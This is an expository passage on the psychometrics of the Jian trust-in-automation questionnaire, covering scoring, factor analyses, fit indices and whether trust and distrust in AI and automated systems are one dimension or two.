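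The five distrust items also come first on the form, so people consider whether a system is deceptive before whether it is reliable. In *Positive bias in the 'Trust in Automated Systems Survey'*, Gutzwiller, Chiou and colleagues studied whether the questionnaire itself could bias people's answers. People rate each item on the finished form from "not at all" to "extremely", so they can give a 6 to both "I am wary of the system" and "I can trust the system", a combination the word study could not have found.

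### One score or two

Jian and colleagues give no scoring rule in the 1998 report. They call the scale a proposal and say that researchers still need to validate it, for instance by checking that people's ratings fall when a system gets worse. Accounts differ on what the 2000 article says about scoring. Wright and colleagues write that Jian, Bisantz and Drury told users to reverse-score the five distrust items, whereas Scharowski and colleagues write only that Jian and colleagues' theory implied reverse-scoring.

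Many researchers reverse-score the distrust items and report one combined score. If T is a person's average on the seven trust items and D is their average on the five distrust items, the combined score is (7T + 5(8 − D)) / 12. A one-point increase in T raises the score by 0.58, and a one-point increase in D lowers it by 0.42. Trust counts for more only because the trust words happened to form seven clusters and the distrust words five.

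Other researchers leave the distrust answers as they are and report T and D separately. They can cite later factor analyses, such as the one in *Multilevel confirmatory factor analysis reveals two distinct human–automation trust constructs* (Yamani, Long and colleagues, 2024). In *Trust, distrust, and appropriate reliance in (X)AI*, Visser, Peters and colleagues (2023) argue that researchers need to understand distrust as well as trust if people are to rely on AI only when it is right. Kohn and colleagues accept either way of scoring. They describe the scale as measuring a single dimension with trust and distrust at opposite ends, but say it can also give separate values for "the trust and distrust dimensions".

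Scoring trust and distrust together or separately can change a study's result. Wright and colleagues scored the same questionnaires both ways for 20 people who had worked with a software agent to classify possible threats. In one scenario, the agent explained its reasoning and showed what it had inferred from the person's input. In another, people had to complete the missing parts of the reasoning themselves, and the combined score was significantly lower. With separate scores, neither difference was significant, though the fall in average trust from 5.16 to 4.50 came close. Distrust rose from 2.14 to 2.55.

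Wright and colleagues prefer separate scores, but in this comparison the combined score gave the clearer result because trust had gone down and distrust had gone up, and both changes moved the combined score in the same direction. If both had gone up, a rise of 1.4 points in distrust would have cancelled out a rise of 1 point in trust.

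## What factor analyses of trust questionnaires have found

Jian, Bisantz and Drury asked people to rate words. Later researchers gave people the finished questionnaire, mostly after experience with a particular machine, and ran factor analyses on the answers. At least seven studies have done this with the Jian scale, and all seven favour two factors, with the distrust items on one and the trust items on the other. Most of these researchers conclude more from this result than it proves.

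### Exploratory factor analysis

Researchers use exploratory factor analysis when they don't want to decide in advance which items belong together. The method treats each answer as a weighted sum of a few factors plus something specific to the item. With two factors, the model is

xᵢ = λᵢ₁F₁ + λᵢ₂F₂ + eᵢ

Here xᵢ is a person's answer to item i, rescaled to have an average of 0 and a variance of 1 across people. F₁ and F₂ are the person's positions on the two factors, and eᵢ is everything else that affects the answer, including random error. The weights λᵢ₁ and λᵢ₂ are the item's loadings. Answers to an item are strongly related to a factor if the loading is near 1 or −1, and only weakly related if it is near 0.

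Researchers use eigenvalues to decide how many factors to keep. Each of the 12 items has a variance of 1, so the total variance is 12, and a factor's eigenvalue is the amount of that total it explains. A common rule is to keep factors with eigenvalues above 1, because a factor below that explains less variance than a single item contributes. In the 503 questionnaires that Wright and colleagues pooled, the first three eigenvalues were 7.20, 1.98 and 0.56, so the rule keeps two factors. The first explains 60% of the variance and the second 16%.

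The sharp drop after the second eigenvalue is better evidence of how many factors there are than the first factor's 60% share of the variance, which could be read as support for one dimension. The method extracts as much variance as it can with the first factor, so when two factors are correlated, the first eigenvalue includes most of the variance they share.

The rule of 1 can keep too many factors, since even random answers produce some eigenvalues above 1. Parallel analysis corrects for this by comparing the eigenvalues with those from random data of the same size. In *Psychometric properties of the Chinese version*, a study that translated the Jian scale, parallel analysis also supported two factors among 310 Chinese adults, with eigenvalues of 5.67 and 2.27. A second sample of 508 adults supported the same structure. The paper describes its result as a replication of the original scale,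 even though Jian and colleagues had concluded that trust and distrust are one dimension. It also averages all 12 items into one score, despite finding two factors.

Once researchers have chosen the number of factors, they rotate them, which is like turning the axes on a map without moving the towns, looking for a position in which each item loads mainly on one factor. Wright and colleagues used a rotation that allowed the factors to correlate. The distrust items loaded at .71 to .87 on one factor, and the trust items loaded at .62 to .93 on the other. No item loaded above .3 on the other group's factor. The twelfth item, "I am familiar with the system", had the weakest loading. When the distrust items were not reverse-scored, the factors correlated at −.56.

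Wright and colleagues write that this rotation fitted slightly better than one that kept the factors uncorrelated. That can't be right, because rotation doesn't change the correlations between items that the model predicts. It only makes the factors easier or harder to interpret.

In the first study in *Measuring trust in artificial intelligence*, 270 people each read about a self-driving car, an assistant for choosing a phone plan or a medical diagnosis app, which performed either well or badly. Two factors emerged again, but "I am wary of the system" loaded on both, at .40 with the other distrust items and at .48 with the trust items. Wariness apparently counted against trust about as much as it counted toward distrust, which is closer to what the one-dimension model predicts.

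### The one-factor and two-factor models

In confirmatory factor analysis, researchers decide beforehand which items belong to which factor. They then test how closely the model reproduces the correlations in the data. The one-factor model has a single attitude A behind all 12 answers:

xᵢ = λᵢA + eᵢ  (items 1 to 12)

If A runs from distrust to trust, the loadings are negative for the five distrust items and positive for the seven trust items. The two-factor model has an attitude D behind the distrust items and an attitude T behind the trust items:

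xᵢ = λᵢD + eᵢ  (items 1 to 5)

xᵢ = λᵢT + eᵢ  (items 6 to 12)

The two-factor model has a distrust factor, D, and a trust factor, T, whose correlation is φ. In the one-factor model, the correlation between any two items is the product of their loadings, λᵢλⱼ. The two-factor model predicts the same for two items on the same factor, but φλᵢλⱼ for a distrust item and a trust item. If φ is −1, D is T reversed, and the two models are identical. If φ is −.5, correlations between distrust and trust items should be half as strong as the one-factor model predicts.

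Twelve items have 66 correlations between them. The one-factor model estimates 12 loadings, which leaves 54 degrees of freedom, or ways in which the model could fail to fit the data. The two-factor model also estimates φ, the correlation between the trust and distrust factors, which leaves 53. The models differ only in that the one-factor model fixes φ at −1.

Spain, Bustamante and Bliss (2008) reported the first test of this kind on the Jian scale in *Towards an empirically developed scale for system trust*. They compared a one-factor model, a model with two uncorrelated factors (φ = 0), and a model with two factors that were free to correlate. Their 60 students did a monitoring task with an automated aid and filled in the questionnaire after each of three trials. The model with two factors that were free to correlate fitted best, so trust and distrust were related but not perfect opposites.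 The familiarity item loaded only .34 on the trust factor, so it shared about 12% of its variance (.34²) with that factor.

This was a small sample for the method. Scharowski and colleagues cite a rule of thumb of 20 observations per estimated parameter. The two-factor model has 25 parameters, counting each item's error variance, so it would need about 500 observations. Sixty students can supply at most 180 questionnaires in three trials, and those aren't independent.

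### Four measures of fit

No model reproduces the data perfectly, so researchers use several measures to judge how far off it is.

Chi-square (χ²) is the total mismatch between the observed correlations and those the model predicts, multiplied by the sample size minus one. If the model is exactly right, chi-square should be close to the number of degrees of freedom. A p-value below .05 means the mismatch is too large to put down to chance, so researchers who want to keep their model hope for a non-significant result. The test's weakness is that even a trivial mismatch is significant in a large sample.

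The RMSEA (root mean square error of approximation) corrects for this by dividing the excess by the degrees of freedom (df) and by the sample size N minus one:

RMSEA = √[(χ² − df) / (df × (N − 1))]

It is 0 if chi-square is no larger than the degrees of freedom, and the usual cut-off is .06.

The SRMR (standardized root mean square residual) is roughly the typical gap between an observed correlation and the predicted one. It should be .08 or less.

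The CFI (comparative fit index) compares the model with a baseline in which no items are correlated at all:

CFI = 1 − (χ² − df) / (χ²₀ − df₀)

The zeros are the baseline's values. A CFI of .90 means that the model removes 90% of the baseline's misfit. The usual cut-off is .95.

These cut-offs come from a 1999 paper by Li-tze Hu and Peter Bentler. They are conventions, and some researchers use looser ones, such as .08 for the RMSEA and .90 for the CFI.

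### The largest test

Scharowski and colleagues registered their plans in advance, and their study has by far the largest sample. Each of their 1,485 participants, all living in the United States, watched two videos and filled in the Jian scale after each, with "AI" in place of "system". One video showed a chatbot and the other a self-driving car, and each participant saw one perform well and the other badly. The chatbot either stated that a mouse is smaller than an elephant or claimed that 50 is bigger than 5,000. The car either drove safely through a city or seemed not to slow down for a pedestrian at a crosswalk.

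The items behaved similarly for all four videos, so the researchers analysed all 2,970 questionnaires together.

| Measure | Usual cut-off | One factor | Two correlated factors |
|---|---|---|---|
| χ² (degrees of freedom) | p above .05 | 2,857 (54), p < .001 | 1,257 (53), p < .001 |
| RMSEA | below .06 | .157 | .103 |
| SRMR | .08 or less | .085 | .051 |
| CFI | .95 or more | .887 | .952 |

(The RMSEA values include a correction for answers that are not normally distributed, so the formula above gives somewhat lower ones.)

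The one-factor model misses every cut-off. The two-factor model does better on every measure but meets only two cut-offs, one of them (CFI) by .002. Scharowski and colleagues reasonably disregard the chi-square test because it is nearly always significant in samples this large. The RMSEA of .103 is harder to dismiss, because it is well above the .06 cut-off and researchers use RMSEA precisely because it allows for sample size. Scharowski and colleagues nevertheless recommend that researchers stop using the one-factor model and report two scores. The results are enough to reject the one-factor model, but they don't show that the two-factor model is right.

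The one-factor model fitted badly even though the choice of videos probably helped it. Half of the questionnaires were about systems that plainly worked and half about systems that plainly failed. People rated the failing systems much lower on trust and much higher on distrust, as they would if trust and distrust were one dimension.

### The other confirmatory tests

Perrig and colleagues, some of whom later worked on the videos, had tested the same models in 2023. They also found that two factors fit better than one, but the fit was acceptable only after they dropped two of the 12 items. Dropping badly fitting items makes almost any model look better. Scharowski and colleagues point out that the 2023 test covered only one AI system, a low-risk one for valuing real estate, and showed that system only when it worked well.

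The second study in *Measuring trust in artificial intelligence* is confirmatory and has 270 new participants. The systems differed in integrity instead of performance, and an app for booking flights replaced the medical one. The two-factor model fit better with "I am wary" among the distrust items (CFI = .96, RMSEA = .09) than among the trust items (CFI = .94, RMSEA = .11), which supports Jian and colleagues' placement of the item. The study has no one-factor model for comparison, so it doesn't show how much better two factors are than one.

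The chi-square test that Wright and colleagues report for their exploratory analysis is evidence that two factors fit the data poorly, though they present it as evidence of a good fit. For all 503 questionnaires, chi-square was 197.2 with 43 degrees of freedom (p < .001), which rejects the model. The large sample might explain that result, but sample size is a less convincing explanation for their smaller dataset, which has only the first questionnaire from each of 91 people. Chi-square for that dataset was 67.6 with 43 degrees of freedom (p = .01). The RMSEA calculated from these values is about .085 for the full dataset and .080 for the smaller one. A confirmatory two-factor model would have fitted no better, because the exploratory model is more flexible and lets every item load on both factors.

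### What the two-factor model gets wrong

The correlations that Wright and colleagues report suggest where the misfit comes from. If all seven trust items measured only one factor, their correlations with the distrust items would be proportional to their loadings. "The system is dependable" has a loading of about .94, and its correlations with the five distrust items average −.48. "I am confident in the system" has a loading of about .85, so its correlations should average about −.43, but they average −.36. "The system provides security" and "The system has integrity" also correlate more weakly with the distrust items than the model predicts.

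The gaps are small, but people who find a system dependable, reliable or trustworthy are more consistently free of distrust than people who feel confident in it or think it has integrity. The trust items may measure more than one thing, although a third factor would probably add little, since its eigenvalue is 0.56. Alternatively, a few items may just be close in meaning, as "dependable" and "reliable" are. Wright and colleagues suggest that some items are too similar to be worth keeping.

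None of this supports the one-factor model, which fits the same data much worse. Distrust items correlate with each other at .64 on average, and trust items at .76. If a single factor explained both, trust items would correlate with distrust items at about −.70 on average, but the actual figure is −.41.

### Newer questionnaires

In the most recent study of another questionnaire, *The trust in AI-generated health advice (TAIGHA) scale and short version (TAIGHA-S)*, Kopka, Majeed and colleagues (2026) asked 385 adults in the United Kingdom to imagine having certain symptoms and decide whether to seek care. The participants then read advice from an AI model, decided again and filled in a new questionnaire with five trust items and five distrust items. A two-factor model had a CFI of .98, an SRMR of .03 and an RMSEA of .07, which is within the looser cut-off of .08 that the researchers had chosen.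 A one-factor model fitted significantly worse, with a chi-square 125 points higher for one extra degree of freedom.

The fit is much better than for the Jian scale, probably partly because of how Kopka and colleagues made the questionnaire. They gave a language model separate definitions of trust and distrust and had it write 60 items. Software then discarded items that were too similar or that didn't group reliably with others, which left 28, and experts reduced these to 10. A questionnaire built with two groups of items is likely to have two factors, regardless of how people's attitudes are structured.

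The two factors correlated at −.84, so they share about 71% of their variance. Some of the items are also nearly opposites. For example, one trust item is about feeling comfortable following the advice, and one distrust item is about feeling uncomfortable following it. Few people would argue that these are separate attitudes. If items like these still form two factors, then perhaps any set of positive and negative statements would, simply because of their wording.

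Biermann, Otten and Ziefle, in *Understanding Trust in Automation*, used a different questionnaire about mobility and medicine, and their exploratory analyses also found separate dimensions for trust and distrust. In a more recent questionnaire, however, from *Development and validation of a scale assessing perceived trustworthiness*, eight items about large language models formed a single dimension among 752 users in the United Kingdom. But those items measure how trustworthy people think a model is, and a distrust factor can appear only if a questionnaire includes items about distrust.

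### How much a better fit proves

A model with two correlated factors can hardly fit worse than a model with one. The one-factor model is the same model with φ fixed at −1, so letting φ take any value can only reduce the mismatch or leave it unchanged. What matters is whether the improvement is larger than one would expect by chance. For one extra parameter, a fall in chi-square of more than 3.84 is significant at the usual 5% level. In the study with videos it fell by about 1,600. (Strictly, one can't subtract chi-squares that include a correction for non-normal answers, but no adjustment would change the verdict on a difference that large.)

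The test therefore shows only that φ differs from −1 by more than chance would explain. Kopka and colleagues' two factors are clearly distinct by this test even though they share most of their variance, and with thousands of questionnaires a correlation of −.95 would also differ significantly from −1. Very few defenders of one dimension would insist on a correlation of exactly −1 for 12 statements on somewhat different subjects. The size of φ is more informative than the test, and it varies a good deal from study to study.

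Comparing two models also doesn't test any others, such as one attitude plus a wording effect on the five distrust items. *Measuring trust in artificial intelligence* acknowledges that its results can't rule out such a model, which could fit about as well as a two-attitude model, or better.

### Repeated answers

Many of these studies gave the same people the questionnaire several times and then treated each completed questionnaire as if it came from a different person, which exaggerates how much data there is. In the set of 503 questionnaires, 322 come from 40 people in two of the six experiments, one of which was designed to give each person the questionnaire 22 times. If one of those 40 people habitually gives low answers to every item, the correlations count that habit once for each questionnaire the person completed.

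Scharowski and colleagues have only two questionnaires per person, about different systems. Halving their chi-squares to allow for this would give about 1,430 for one factor and 630 for two, so two factors would still fit far better. Wright and colleagues checked the effect of repetition using their dataset of 91 first questionnaires, and the eigenvalues again indicated two factors (8.13 and 1.47, followed by 0.54). But φ was −.69 in this dataset, compared with −.56 in the full one. So repetition doesn't create the second factor, though it may make trust and distrust look more separate than they are.

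Before their analysis, Wright and colleagues also removed questionnaires they considered contradictory, in which at least three distrust answers were the same as at least four trust answers. This rule excludes people like the chatbot user with high trust and high distrust, who answered 6 to everything. Excluding them makes trust and distrust look more like opposites, which works against the two-dimension model. Wright and colleagues still found two factors, although the rule also removed careless answers that could have produced a false second factor.

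Yamani and colleagues dealt with repeated answers more thoroughly. They combined four experiments in which 129 students did several tasks in a simple flight simulator, with an alarm system that was usually but not always right. Their multilevel analysis splits each answer into the person's average over all trials and that trial's deviation from the average, then fits the same model to both parts. The averages show whether people who generally trust the alarm more also distrust it less, and the deviations show whether a person's distrust falls on the trials where their trust rises.

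Yamani and colleagues found that trust and distrust were separate factors, only loosely correlated. This is the best evidence that the second factor doesn't come from counting the same people many times. However, they assumed the two-factor structure from earlier work and tested whether it fit their data, so the study is less of a test of one factor against two than its title suggests. The sample of 129 people is also small for comparing people's averages, however many times each person answered.

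### Two factors or two facets of one attitude

Two facets of one general attitude would fit exactly as well as two correlated attitudes, and a little algebra shows why. Let G be a person's general attitude toward a system, which affects both factors:

T = aG + u

D = −bG + v

Here a and b are the strengths of the two effects, and u and v are whatever is specific to trust and to distrust. If u and v are unrelated to each other and to G, the correlation between T and D is −ab. To match the −.56 that Wright and colleagues found, a and b could both be .75, or a could be .9 and b .62. Each combination predicts exactly the same 66 correlations as the model with two correlated factors, so even a larger sample couldn't distinguish them.

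*Measuring trust in artificial intelligence* also mentions this possibility, and concludes that the scale is suitable for measuring trust because its 12 items are highly consistent with each other. The evidence for that is Cronbach's alpha, a measure of consistency that depends on the number of items k and, for rescaled answers, on the average correlation r between them:

α = kr / (1 + (k − 1)r)

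Alpha was .94 in the first study, but a high alpha doesn't show that the items measure one thing. The 66 correlations that Wright and colleagues report average .55 after reverse-scoring. That also gives an alpha of .94, yet their data clearly require two factors. Even if all the correlations between trust items and distrust items were 0, alpha would still be .86.

If a and b are equal, the loadings and factor correlation from Wright and colleagues imply that the general attitude, G, accounts for about two thirds of the variance in a combined score. Most of the rest is specific to trust or to distrust, and only a little is random error. The combined score would be a fair summary of people's overall view, but two people with the same score could still differ quite a lot in what they think.

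To find out whether there are two attitudes or two facets, researchers need a variable from outside the questionnaire. Any variable connected with trust and distrust only through the general attitude G must have correlations with T and D in the ratio a to −b. If a and b are equal, for example, such a variable that correlates at .4 with trust must correlate at −.4 with distrust. If one variable had correlations of .4 and −.4, and another had .4 and 0, a general attitude alone could not explain both.

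Yamani and colleagues had some outside variables of this kind because their students also filled in a second trust questionnaire, which follows Lee and See's account and has separate items on what a system does, how it works and why its designers built it. The trust factor from the Jian scale predicted scores on all three sets of items, with small to medium effects, and the distrust factor predicted none. Yamani and colleagues take this as a sign that the distrust items measure something else. They may be right, but a general attitude that affects trust strongly and distrust only weakly could also have produced this result, since the imbalance was the same for all three variables.

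## How strongly trust and distrust scores are related, across people and across systems

Published correlations between trust and distrust scores range from about −.3 to −.8. At −.95, a distrust score would add almost nothing to what researchers know from a trust score, but at −.50 it would add a good deal. Much of the spread in published correlations comes from which systems or people the respondents rate, and from how closely the distrust items mirror the trust items.

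### Correcting for random error

Some of the variation in any questionnaire score is random, because people misread an item or hesitate between a 4 and a 5. The reliability of a score is the share of its variance that is not random error. Random error in a trust score is unrelated to random error in a distrust score, so it weakens the correlation between them. If two attitudes were exact opposites and each score had a reliability of .80, the scores would correlate at only −.80. To undo this, researchers divide the observed correlation by the square root of the product of the two reliabilities:

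corrected correlation = observed correlation / √(reliability of trust score × reliability of distrust score)

In the example, that is −.80 / √(.80 × .80), or −1.

Researchers usually estimate reliability with Cronbach's alpha. In alpha, anything the items in a set share counts as reliable, including a person's habit of giving high answers. The correction therefore removes only error that varies from item to item.

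Wright and colleagues don't report a corrected correlation for the Jian scale, but one can calculate it from the item correlations they publish. For all 503 questionnaires, the average correlations (.64 among distrust items, .76 among trust items and .41 between the two sets after reverse-scoring) give reliabilities of .90 for the distrust score and .96 for the trust score, and a correlation of −.54 between the two scores in their original direction. The correction raises this to −.59. A shortcut that uses only the item correlations gives the same answer:

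−.41 / √(.64 × .76) = −.59

Random error therefore explains little of the distance from −1. With scores this reliable, exact opposites would have correlated at −.93.

The same calculation gives −.73 (95% confidence interval about −.59 to −.83) when it uses only the first questionnaire from each of the 91 people. The two estimates are just about compatible, and neither is close to −1. Scharowski and colleagues found a correlation of −.70 and reliabilities of .94 and .88, which gives a correlation of −.77 after correcting for unreliability.

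### How close to −1 counts as one

There are no definitive criteria for deciding that two constructs are redundant, but researchers generally take a correlation of .90 as a sign that they are, according to Min and Zickar (2022) in *The Development and Validation of an Interpersonal Distrust Scale*, a study of distrust between coworkers. A correlation of −.90 counts too, because only the size matters. Kopka and colleagues likewise treat a correlation above .90 between two questionnaires as a sign that they measure nearly the same thing. Two scores that correlate at .90 share 81% of their variance.

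*Trust and Distrust Scale Development* (Rusk, 2018), a dissertation about online shopping, uses a stricter limit of .85 for the heterotrait-monotrait ratio. This is another name for the shortcut above, which divides the average correlation between items from different sets by the square root of the product of the average correlations within each set.

Rusk also uses the Fornell-Larcker test, which has no fixed limit. For each factor, the researcher averages the share of variance that the factor explains in its own items and takes the square root. If the correlation between two factors is larger than the square root for either one, they overlap too much to count as distinct. *The persuasive power of large language models* (2026) applied this test to beliefs about an AI system's benevolence and its integrity. These correlated at .966, above the square roots of .814 and .899, so the study merged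 them. However, *Measuring and identifying factors of individuals' trust in Large Language Models* (2025) kept emotional and reasoned trust separate despite a correlation of .94, because they related differently to other measures. In practice, researchers don't rely on a threshold alone if they have other reasons to keep two scores.

The corrected correlations for the Jian scale (−.59, −.73 and −.77) are all smaller in size than the .85 and .90 limits. The Fornell-Larcker result is closer to its cutoff. In the study by Scharowski and colleagues, an alpha of .88 for five distrust items implies an average correlation of about .59 between them, which is a rough estimate of the share of variance their factor explains. The square root of that share is .77, the same size as the corrected correlation. But this test is easier to pass when the items within each set nearly repeat each other, so a researcher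 could improve the result by writing five versions of one statement.

It may help to translate these correlations into numbers of people. If trust and distrust both follow a bell curve and are unrelated, 25% of people will be above average on both. At −.59 the figure is 15%, at −.77 it is 11%, and at −.90 it is still 7%. (Being above average is not the same as being high. Where average trust is 2 out of 7, someone who answers 3 is above average.)

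### People who watched the same video

The correlation of −.70 that Scharowski and colleagues found comes from all four videos together, so it combines differences between the videos with differences between people who watched the same video. They don't separate the two, but the calculation below does, using the averages, standard deviations and group sizes they published.

| Video | Questionnaires | Average trust (SD) | Average distrust (SD) |
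|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot that worked | 738 | 4.57 (1.27) | 2.31 (1.25) |
| Chatbot that failed | 747 | 2.00 (1.24) | 4.81 (1.55) |
| Car that worked | 747 | 4.10 (1.34) | 2.90 (1.25) |
| Car that failed | 738 | 2.06 (1.18) | 4.95 (1.26) |

The calculation uses the covariance, which is the correlation multiplied by the two standard deviations. Unlike a correlation, a covariance can be split into parts that add up to the total. Across all the questionnaires, the standard deviations are 1.71 for trust and 1.77 for distrust, so the total covariance is −.70 × 1.71 × 1.77 = −2.12.

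To calculate the part between videos, one multiplies each video's distance from the overall average for trust (3.18) by its distance from the overall average for distrust (3.74). For the chatbot that worked, this is 1.39 × −1.43, or −1.99. The average over the four videos, weighted by the number of questionnaires, is −1.34. The rest of the total, −.78, comes from differences between people who watched the same video.

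Dividing each part by its own standard deviations turns it back into a correlation:

between videos: −1.34 / (1.16 × 1.16) ≈ −1.00

within videos: −.78 / (1.26 × 1.33) ≈ −.46

So the videos' average trust and distrust scores are almost perfectly negatively correlated, but among people who watched the same video, the two scores are only moderately related. Differences within a video are smaller, so random error makes up a larger share of them. If the amount of error is the same for every video, the correlation within videos is about −.55 after correcting for that error.

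The calculation assumes that the published −.70 covers all the questionnaires together, and it does not account for each person rating two videos. If the true figure is within the published confidence interval of −.68 to −.72, the uncorrected correlation within videos is between −.43 and −.50. This correlation is an average over four videos and could be weaker for some of them. Average trust in the failing systems was about 2, one point above the lowest possible answer, so many people with especially high distrust had little room to report especially low trust.

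The correlation between videos is calculated from only four averages, which fall into two clusters, and two clusters far apart will always produce a correlation close to 1 or −1. The −.95 in the study of words has the same problem. The sizes of the changes are better evidence. Average trust was 2.57 points higher for the chatbot that worked than for the one that failed, and distrust was 2.50 points lower. For the car, the differences were 2.04 and 2.05. If good performance built trust without removing distrust, the changes would not match so closely.

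About 63% of the total covariance comes from the differences between videos. A study that showed people only systems that worked would therefore probably find a correlation much weaker than −.70, even with the same questionnaire and the same people. A combined score loses very little information when comparing a good system with a bad one, but it loses more when comparing users of the same system.

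Studies of coworkers also suggest that the correlation depends on whom people rate. In one sample of 770 employees, Min and Zickar found that nearly everyone reported high distrust (average 5.32 out of 7, standard deviation 0.98), and it correlated with trust at only −.32. In another sample, 370 employees rated coworkers they dealt with every week. Distrust varied more (standard deviation 1.55), and the correlation was −.61.

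Wright and colleagues also report correlations across the 20 people who worked with a software agent, separately for each of four scenarios. Trust and distrust had a significant negative correlation in three scenarios but not in the fourth, where people had to complete the agent's reasoning themselves. This doesn't show that the two were less closely related in that scenario. With 20 people, a correlation has to be stronger than about −.44 to be significant, so if the true correlation were −.46 in every scenario, one or two non-significant results would be unsurprising.

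### Two explanations for the weaker correlation

The correlation may be weaker within videos partly because people who watch the same video differ less in their trust than people who watch different ones, and a narrower range usually weakens a correlation. But the narrower range can't fully explain the difference, because if trust and distrust were one attitude plus random error, the corrected correlation would be −1 within videos as well as between them.

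One possible explanation is that trust and distrust are two attitudes with a shared cause. Everyone who sees a chatbot fail has a reason to trust it less and distrust it more, so the averages move in opposite directions. Some personal differences, however, affect only one attitude. For instance, one viewer may be impressed by how fluently the chatbot writes, and another may suspect the company behind it. These differences weaken the correlation among people who watch the same video, but they average out over about 740 people.

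The other explanation needs only one attitude. Suppose that A is a person's attitude, measured from the middle of the scale, and that h is a habit of giving high or low answers regardless of the question. Leaving out random error and a constant, the scores are

T = A + h

D = −A + h

The habit has about the same average in every large group, so when average trust is higher in one group than another, average distrust is still lower by the same amount. Within a group, people with a high h score higher on both trust and distrust, which moves the correlation between the two away from −1.

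The habit would not need to be strong to account for the entire gap, since a typical shift of around half a point in people's answers would be enough. After random error is subtracted, each score has a variance of about 1.41 within videos. Under this model, that equals the variance of the attitude (A) plus the variance of the habit (h), and the covariance between the two scores, −.78, equals the variance of h minus the variance of A. Solving the two equations gives a variance of 1.09 for the attitude and .32 for the habit, so the habit's standard deviation is about 0.56.

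Splitting the covariance therefore can't show which explanation is right. Researchers would need separate evidence of how strong these habits are.

### Questionnaires with their own distrust items

Visser and colleagues, who favour two dimensions, cite Rusk in writing that few efforts have been made to settle the question with data. The developers of the Jian scale thought that trust and distrust were opposites, so a fairer test is a questionnaire whose developers defined distrust separately and wrote items for it. If trust and distrust scores on such a questionnaire still have a correlation close to −1, the case for two dimensions is weak.

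For the TAIGHA scale, which measures trust and distrust in AI health advice, Kopka and colleagues defined trust as a willingness to follow advice that one expects to help, and distrust as a protective stance toward advice that one expects to be harmful. The two scores correlated at −.79. Corrected for their reliabilities of .94 and .93, the correlation is about −.85, which is at Rusk's limit and not far from .90. The trust score was more strongly related to the distrust score than to the Jian scale, another trust questionnaire, with which it correlated at .67.

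The two TAIGHA scores also have similar relationships with most of the other questionnaires that the participants filled in.

| Other measure | Correlation with trust | Correlation with distrust |
|---|---|---|
| Jian scale | .67 | −.66 |
| General tendency to trust technology | .53 | −.46 |
| Ease of reading | .19 | −.18 |
| Belief in one's own abilities | .13 | −.11 |
| Mental effort the task required | −.14 | .25 |

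In the first four rows, the correlations with trust and distrust are nearly equal in size and opposite in sign, as one would expect if both scores measured a single attitude. Mental effort is weakly related to both scores, but more closely to distrust. Behaviour is the clearest exception to the pattern. Among the 146 people whose first decision differed from the AI's advice, switching to the advice correlated at .35 with trust and −.19 with distrust.

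Kopka and colleagues suggest that efforts to reduce distrust may not increase trust. A correlation of about −.85 gives little support to this, although a correlation across people can't show what would happen if the advice changed.

All 385 participants read advice from the same AI model, so this strong correlation doesn't come from mixing good and bad systems. The advice did vary, though, because each participant had one of 27 sets of symptoms in mind. The correlation is much stronger than the −.55 for people who watched the same video and filled in the Jian scale. The most likely reason is that all ten TAIGHA items concern following or relying on one piece of advice, whereas the two sets of Jian items are about different subjects.

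Rusk found weaker correlations between ratings that one might expect to be opposites. In the survey, 112 business students each thought of an online shop where they had bought something or decided not to, and rated its competence, incompetence, integrity, deceit, benevolence and malevolence on separate sets of items. Competence correlated with incompetence at −.51, integrity with deceit at −.56, and benevolence with malevolence at only −.34. Correcting for random error changes these only slightly, to roughly −.58, −.60 and −.36.

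Benevolence and malevolence have the weakest correlation, probably because a customer can sensibly give low answers to both sets of items. For example, one benevolence item is about whether the shop would make sacrifices for the customer, and one malevolence item is about whether it wants to cause harm, but most shops would do neither.

Integrity is harder for the one-dimension model to explain. Students' ratings of a shop's integrity correlated more strongly with their ratings of its competence (.69) than with their ratings of its deceit (−.56), although deceit is the opposite of integrity and competence is a different quality. Two separate attitudes could explain this, but so could a tendency to answer all the favourable statements similarly.

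Rusk also asked the students directly about their overall trust and distrust, apparently with one item for each, and found a correlation of −.76. A single item usually has more random error than an average of several, and alpha can't be calculated for it. If each item had a reliability of .80, the corrected correlation would be −.95. Rusk's data on particular qualities of a shop can therefore support two dimensions, while the data on students' overall judgments can support one.

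Before the survey, Rusk had academics, IT professionals and students sort the statements into categories, and treated their agreement as evidence that trust and distrust are separate. This evidence has the same weakness as the study of words behind the Jian scale, because it is about what the statements mean rather than what people feel.

Wildman, Thayer and colleagues (2025) developed a similar questionnaire for the workplace in *Interpersonal trust and distrust at work*. Wright and colleagues describe an earlier version of that work as showing that trust and distrust are separable. Min and Zickar report the most thoroughly corrected correlation. They asked the 370 employees about their coworkers twice, two weeks apart, so they could also remove error from passing moods, which alpha does not capture. The result was −.62, well short of redundancy. But Min and Zickar call trust and distrust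 "functionally independent", even though the two share 38% of their variance and so are not independent in the ordinary sense.

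## Whether the second factor comes from the wording of the items

All five distrust items on the Jian scale are unfavourable to the system, and all seven trust items are favourable. If people answer favourable and unfavourable statements differently, whatever the reason, the items will form two factors that look like trust and distrust. *Factors Defined by Negatively Keyed Items* (Schmitt and Stults, 1985) gives an example of the same problem from research on stress at work. In one questionnaire, all eight items about conflicting demands describe something stressful, while all six items about unclear demands describe a job without that stress. If the two sets of items form separate factors, nobody can tell whether the cause is their different topics or the fact that one set describes stress and the other its absence.

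### Agreement bias

Agreement bias is the habit of giving high or low answers regardless of the question. *Reversed Item Bias* (Weijters, Baumgartner and Schillewaert) places it at the last stage of answering, when someone has understood the item and formed a view and only has to pick a number.

A small calculation shows how it creates a second factor. Suppose that people have only one attitude, A, which explains 60% of the variance in their answers to every item. Agreement bias, h, explains 10%, and random error explains the other 30%. If A, h and the errors are unrelated and each has a variance of 1, the answers are

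trust items: xᵢ = √.6 A + √.1 h + √.3 eᵢ

distrust items: xᵢ = −√.6 A + √.1 h + √.3 eᵢ

The correlation between two items comes from what they share:

two trust items, or two distrust items: .6 + .1 = .7

one of each: −.6 + .1 = −.5

The two-factor model does not include h. It explains a correlation of .7 within each set by giving every item a loading of √.7, or .84. It then predicts a correlation of .7φ between a trust item and a distrust item, so the factor correlation φ has to be −.5 / .7, or −.71. The model fits these correlations perfectly but represents two distinct attitudes, although only one exists. The eigenvalues would be 7.54 and 1.46, followed by ten of 0.30, so keeping factors with eigenvalues above 1 also gives two factors.

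These invented numbers are close to real ones. In the 91 first questionnaires that Wright and colleagues analysed, distrust items correlate with each other at .70 on average, trust items at .79, and items from different sets at −.54. The second eigenvalue is 1.47. If agreement bias alone kept φ away from −1, it would have to explain about 10% of the variance in an average answer in these 91 questionnaires, and about 14% in the full set of 503.

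If a is the attitude's share of the variance and h now stands for the share of agreement bias, the general formula is

φ = −(a − h) / (a + h)

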